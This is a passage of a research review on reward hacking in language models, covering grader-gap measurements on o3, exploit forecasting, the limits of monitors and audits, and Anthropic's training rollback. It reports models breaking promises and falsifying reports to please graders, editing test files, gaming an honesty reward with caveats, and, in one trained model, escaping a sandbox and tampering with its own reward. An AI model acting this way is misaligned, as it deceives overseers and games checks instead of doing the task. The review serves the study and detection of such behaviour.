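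### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Testing any of this requires measuring reward-seeking, and a model's written reasoning is an unreliable measure because a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without mentioning them. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

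Højmark and colleagues measured how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. They avoided stating those beliefs in the prompt, because a model may recognise the test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that.

Instead they fine-tuned the model on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. Half described an automatic grader that favours one coding style, and the other half described another authority that favours the opposite style. A second copy of the model read documents with the two preferences swapped. The measure is

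grader gap = rate of the style when the grader favours it − rate when the other authority favours it

The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The documents described only what each authority preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

The documents include a second authority because a model may assume that one party shares another's preferences. In preliminary tests, the researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that EU law favoured a certain way of building lists, it inferred that the leadership must support EU law and adopted that style. With only one authority in the documents, a model whose goal was to help users could look like a reward-seeker, because it might assume that users shared the grader's preferences.

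To validate the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each to please a different authority: the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified each version's authority. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, plausibly, since the original model already favoured the grader. But it means the measure is better at detecting changes than at establishing which authority a model ultimately favours.

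### Results for o3 and for models trained to hack

The main experiment used four checkpoints from one o3 training run that included no safety training. For each checkpoint, the researchers fine-tuned 36 copies to cover every combination of styles and authorities, then tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. The average grader gap grew from early to late checkpoints. The gap changed much less when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and EU law, so the growth is unlikely to be only a result of later checkpoints learning the documents better. The grader gap clearly grew on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on two of the other main sets.

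A second experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish its coding task. One set of documents described leaders who demand honesty and a grader that rewards finishing the task, and the other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
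|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. After it read documents about a grader that rewards honesty, it mostly kept its promise, even though the same documents described leaders who wanted the task finished. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern. These results are good evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward.

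Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to edit the test files when Redwood Research trained them on coding problems. The next table gives the average grader gap, in percentage points, for one coding style on short Python tasks.

| Model | Before training to hack | After training to hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The invented documents never mentioned test files, so the models had learned more than one exploit. Kimi K2.5 changed less, which fits Redwood's impression that it had developed a weaker tendency to hack. The documents may also have suited Kimi K2.5 less well because they described OpenAI's graders and leadership, and it isn't an OpenAI model.

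None of these experiments varied the number of training environments. The o3 checkpoints differ in how much training they received, so they support the claim that reward-seeking can grow during a run, but they don't show that variety caused the growth. Great variety may not be necessary, since training the Redwood models on coding problems alone raised the grader gap sharply. But those measurements also used coding tasks, and the behavior may not extend much beyond them.

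### A replication that found no effect

The o3 result comes from one run of one model family, so replication is important. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but did not find the effect. This is evidence against the idea that any substantial amount of such training makes a model noticeably more reward-seeking.

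The two results may differ because Olmo's training was too short, or not varied enough, for a rare pattern to take over. That would fit Meinke's model, but the model has no known threshold, so it could explain almost any negative result this way. Olmo's rewards may also have offered less advantage to a model that thought about the grader.

Alternatively, earlier stages of training may have made such thoughts rarer. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often Olmo models mention that someone may be evaluating them. The rate was about 1% during pretraining, rose during supervised fine-tuning, and fell sharply during direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses. Reinforcement learning then raised it again. Olmo may therefore have been unlikely to think about its grader when reinforcement learning began.

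Later training changed that inclination. The only difference between OLMo 3.1 32B and OLMo 3 32B is about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, and the newer version mentioned evaluation roughly twice as often. It also used a few of the shortcuts that Helff and colleagues looked for, while the earlier version used none. A model that mentions an evaluation isn't necessarily obeying the grader, but these findings suggest that a longer run might give a different result from vigji's.

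The measure could also have missed an effect. To show one, a model has to learn what the documents say, remember it during an unrelated coding task, and connect the grader they describe with whatever it has learned about its own training. Højmark and colleagues got reliable results only after revising their documents and fine-tuning method many times. They warn that a negative result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the method needs more work.

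Applying the same measure to an Olmo model that has learned to hack could tell these apart. Golechha and colleagues have such models, and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo was among their most misaligned, so wider effects can occur in this model family. If the measure showed a large grader gap in the hacking model, the negative result for the ordinary Olmo checkpoints would be much more convincing.

### Whether the habit stays where graders are

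A model that follows graders on many tasks may not do so on others. *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* includes the view that o3 wants to solve the task only in certain coding contexts, and wouldn't tamper with its reward signal if it could. The later experiments on promises and falsified reports suggest that o3's training affected more than its coding style, but they don't show that o3 valued reward for its own sake, because the measure can't distinguish that from following graders for some other reason.

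Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, suggests that a model may learn to follow automatic graders literally but pay more attention to intentions when a person will judge the work. This separation depends on the model's ability to tell the two situations apart and, in Meinke's terms, limits how far reward-seeking transfers.

It also complicates the apparently simple remedy of removing information about AI training from the text a model learns from. Removing details of particular training environments should make reward-seeking rarer and less effective in those environments. But if the text contained less about automatic graders in general, the model might no longer associate its literal-minded behaviour with them, and could start behaving the same way with people. Puria presents this as a possibility, not the most likely outcome, and no experiment has tested it.

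## Predicting and detecting the onset during a run

Højmark and colleagues' method for measuring reward-seeking needs dozens of fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, which would take too much compute for a routine check during training. Developers need signs of reward hacking that take less compute to check, and they need them before the damage becomes hard to undo.

### Forecasting from smaller runs

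Deng and colleagues forecast the onset before the run begins by simulating the planned run 100 times, using the simulator they fitted to ten runs of a small model. The simulator predicted the median onset and also ranked eight recipes for a larger model by how soon hacking would begin. The rank correlation between the predicted and real orders was 0.85, where 1 is perfect. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict the order in five other runs worked less well, with a correlation of 0.67, probably because onset varies so much between runs.

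Both methods had an error of exactly zero for one recipe, which used a low learning rate. Deng and colleagues record the last training step as the onset for any run that never reaches it, so the zero errors probably mean that this recipe rarely or never led to widespread hacking. Excluding this recipe raises the simulator's average error from 11.3% to 12.9%.

They then used the simulator to choose the order of the training prompts. The four chosen orders delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders, and honest accuracy before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. The gain over a random order may be smaller, because the standard orders included easy-to-hard, which led to earlier hacking than many alternatives.

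The ten small runs took less computing time than three runs of the larger model, so the simulator saves computation when a developer wants to compare many recipes. However, the developer must first label every rollout in the small runs as a hack or not. The forecast therefore covers only exploits the developer can already recognise.

### Estimating exploit rates that are too low to measure

EleutherAI looked for a rising exploit rate in the model itself, while exploits were still too rare to count. It used importance sampling, which estimates the probability of a rare event by sampling from a distribution where the event is common and then reweighting the results. Here the samples differ in how the model's reasoning begins. If z is the opening of the reasoning, then

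estimated exploit rate = average of [1 if the response exploits, otherwise 0] × p(z) / q(z)

where p(z) is the probability that the model would write this opening itself, and q(z) is the probability that the substitute source writes it.

Suppose a certain opening leads the model to exploit half the time, but the model writes it only once in a million responses. The exploit rate through this opening is 1 in 2 million. If another source writes the opening one time in ten, then one sample in twenty contains an exploit, and each of those has a weight of 0.000001 / 0.1 = 0.00001. The weighted average is again 1 in 2 million, but a few hundred samples are enough to estimate it.

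The estimate is unreliable if the source rarely writes the openings that lead to exploits. For example, if the model also exploits in 1 response in 10,000 after another opening that the source almost never writes, the estimate will usually be about 200 times too low.

EleutherAI produced its openings using a method it calls reasoning interpolation. It fine-tuned a copy of the model, the donor, to answer coding problems with exploits and without reasoning. When the donor reasoned before answering, it still used exploits about 34% of the time, and its reasoning generally showed an intent to do so. EleutherAI used the first words of that reasoning as openings for the original model. Because the fine-tuning did not train the reasoning directly, the openings should still resemble the original model's reasoning.

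The model typically gave the donor's five-word openings a probability hundreds of thousands of times higher than openings written by another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The donor's openings also led to exploits 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Sonnet's.

The model studied was the GPT-OSS-20B that EleutherAI had fine-tuned on exploits. A response counted as an exploit if it passed a problem's vulnerable verifier but failed the secure one. The table compares the estimates with the rates in ordinary samples.

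| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

Over the first three checkpoints, the estimates were between about 600 and 100,000 times too low. They also fluctuated, because each was typically based on ten or fewer successful exploits. Some later estimates exceeded 100%, which the formula allows when a few samples have very large weights.

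The early estimates were too low mainly because the donor's openings steer towards an exploit from the start, while most of the first exploits looked accidental. EleutherAI concludes that the method cannot certify a run as safe. Developers also cannot use it to train rare exploits away, because it misses the most likely ones.

It seemed to do better on four exploit types that did not appear in ordinary samples until checkpoint 25. At that checkpoint, the estimate was 0.08% and the measured rate was 0.10%. This agreement may be luck, because the estimate for these types had fallen by a factor of about 800 between checkpoints 6 and 15.

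### Whether the trend predicts which exploits emerge

The trend in the estimates was more informative than their level. For each exploit type, EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever pass 10%. The rate passed 10% in six of the 16 cases.

The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case that passed 10% has a steeper slope than a randomly chosen case that did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

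| Source of the openings | AUC after two checkpoints | AUC after three checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Donor copied from the same model | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Donor from another model family | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

By the third checkpoint, the slopes ranked all six emerging cases above the other ten. But EleutherAI warns that the test was much easier than forecasting a real run. Eight of the ten negative cases came from control training on unrelated material, so the method mostly had to distinguish a model that was learning exploits from one that was not. Only two came from the model that learned to exploit, and random scores would rank those two last among that model's eight exploit types one time in 28.

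The training data may have made the task easier still. EleutherAI describes the tested exploits as different in type from those the model practised. But it also says the training set was the 611 test problems, and its epoch counts fit that number better than the 674 problems set aside for training. If the model practised the tested exploits, the result provides no evidence about exploits that are new to it.

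The models also learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, which gave smoother learning curves and allowed more experiments. In reinforcement learning, the same environment can lead to hacking in one run and not in another, and nobody has tested the method on such runs. The donor also needs examples of each exploit, so an unanticipated exploit could emerge without warning unless it resembles the known ones.

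EleutherAI suggested a simpler alarm, which it had not yet tested. Developers could include some easily hackable problems, or "canaries", in an evaluation set and watch whether the exploit rate on them rises.

### What the verifier's verdicts cannot reveal

These methods all start from a known exploit. Moya and colleagues, who derived the condition under which the hacked share grows, also proved that the training logs are not enough without some knowledge of this kind.

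A verifier that tests sorting programs only on lists without repeated numbers accepts both programs that keep repeats and programs that drop them. Its verdicts are the same whether the designers want repeats kept, want them dropped, or do not care.

Suppose there is one training run for each case, with the same starting policy and the same random numbers. The runs sample the same first response, receive the same reward and make the same update, so every later step is the same too. The runs therefore produce identical logs, even if the logs include every response, parameter and gradient. Three limits follow from this.

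- **Detection.** If the designers don't care about repeats, no accepted program is wrong. If they want repeats kept, some are. A monitor that uses only the logs gives the same answer in both cases, so its chance of detecting hacks equals its false-alarm rate.
- **Identification.** Suppose the monitor knows that some accepted programs are wrong. It still cannot work out which ones, because the logs stay the same if keeping and dropping repeats swap places as the correct behaviour. Whatever the monitor concludes about a program is right in one case and wrong in the other, so in at least one of them it errs at least half the time.
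- **Control.** No correction based only on the logs can guarantee fewer exploits without also risking correct answers. An update that makes dropping repeats rarer helps if the designers want repeats kept and does harm if they want them dropped. A KL penalty has the same limitation, since it restricts how far the policy moves but not whether it moves towards correct answers.

The proofs rule out guarantees that hold regardless of what the designers want, but some monitors could still work on some tasks. For example, someone who knows that repeats matter can read the same logs and immediately pick out the wrong programs.

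EleutherAI's forecast is consistent with these results because it relied on examples of each exploit and on a secure verifier. Both contain information about correctness that the vulnerable verifier's verdicts lack.

### Auditing some of the responses

Moya and colleagues propose to supply the missing information through audits, which check whether an accepted response is really correct. Training then uses the results to push against exploits. Write g for the direction that raises the acceptance rate fastest, and h for the direction that raises the probability of exploits fastest, as estimated from the audits. The corrected update is

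g − λ × (h minus its component along g)

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Removing the component along g means that the correction does not change how fast acceptance is rising at that moment. Since every accepted response is either correct or an exploit, any growth that the correction takes away from exploits goes to correct responses. The exploits decline only if λ is large enough to outweigh the verifier's push towards them.

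Auditors can check a random sample of the accepted responses. If they check each one with probability 1/4 and each exploit they find counts four times in training, the estimate of h is right on average, but noisier than if they checked them all.

The researchers tested this on the task in which Qwen2-0.5B had to replace digits but could earn full reward by copying a hint. Each run had 320 rollouts, and the table shows averages over five seeds on test prompts.

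| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | None | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with the correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with the correction | Half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| GRPO with the correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| GRPO with the simpler correction | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| GRPO with the simpler correction | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

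The effect is large, and auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took only about 72 audits per run. The simpler correction, which subtracts all of h and in effect penalizes audited exploits, did at least as well by the end, so the audits matter more than the refinement. But the refinement sped up learning. With full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts after five of the 20 rounds was 85.0% with the refinement and 65.6% with the simpler correction.

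This was a favourable case, because exploits were common from the start and the auditors never made mistakes. If only one accepted response in 1,000 were an exploit, 72 random audits would have just a 7% chance of finding any. A 95% chance would take about 3,000 audits. A small number of random audits can therefore correct a common exploit, but detecting one early, while it is still rare, takes many more.

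### Reading the logs for signs of hacking

A language model can read far more responses than human auditors can. Wang and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could find the onset of hacking in their six hacked runs, where they knew the true onset because they had planted the judge's biases. They gave the agent the prompts, answers, grading criteria and total scores from each run, but not the planted bias or the score without its bonus. The agent compared early answers with late ones, guessed what shortcut the policy had learned, wrote code to count how often it appeared, and narrowed down the step at which it took hold.

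The best version placed the onset within the reference interval in four runs and missed it by five or six steps in the other two. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was less reliable. With Anthropic's Opus model, it dated one onset 180 steps too early. A simpler monitor that examined each step separately detected no hacking in three of the six runs, perhaps because a gradual change in style is hard to see without comparing steps.

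The limits that Moya and colleagues proved still hold. Besides the verdicts, the agent can use the grading criteria and its own knowledge of what a good answer looks like. It also needs answers from after the onset to compare against, so it can only date hacking that has already begun, not predict it. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison gives no false-alarm rate.

### The rollback of Claude Mythos Preview

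Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of production reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview, one of its large language models, after seeing signs of reward hacking.

The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes when the prompt did not. It had also learned to game a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding many disclaimers and caveats to its answers. People can recognise both habits by reading the responses, even if the reward is rising normally.

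Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint that predated these habits and changed the environments so that the model would not learn them again. Both steps are needed, because a model returned to an earlier checkpoint will eventually find the exploit again if the reward isn't fixed.

Anthropic had been building monitoring tools since Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it did not detect the model's tendency to hack until late in training. By 2026, an automated system reviewed every environment before and during training, and a person ruled on each one it flagged. That spring, reward hacks and misconfigurations began to accumulate faster than staff could filter or fix them. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking and so make hacking harder to detect.

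In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software, set a common specification for rewards and environments, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacks, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

To find out what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments it knew were hackable. The model became strongly motivated to score well. In simulations it broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training and several of the company's public models did not misbehave as much. This is good evidence that reward hacking in training can cause serious misbehaviour. But every environment in this run was hackable,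 so the result is of little help in estimating how much harm a few such environments do in an ordinary mix.

Anthropic found that, even with better detection, flawed environments sometimes stayed in training longer than necessary because human reviewers had dismissed correct flags as false positives. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.
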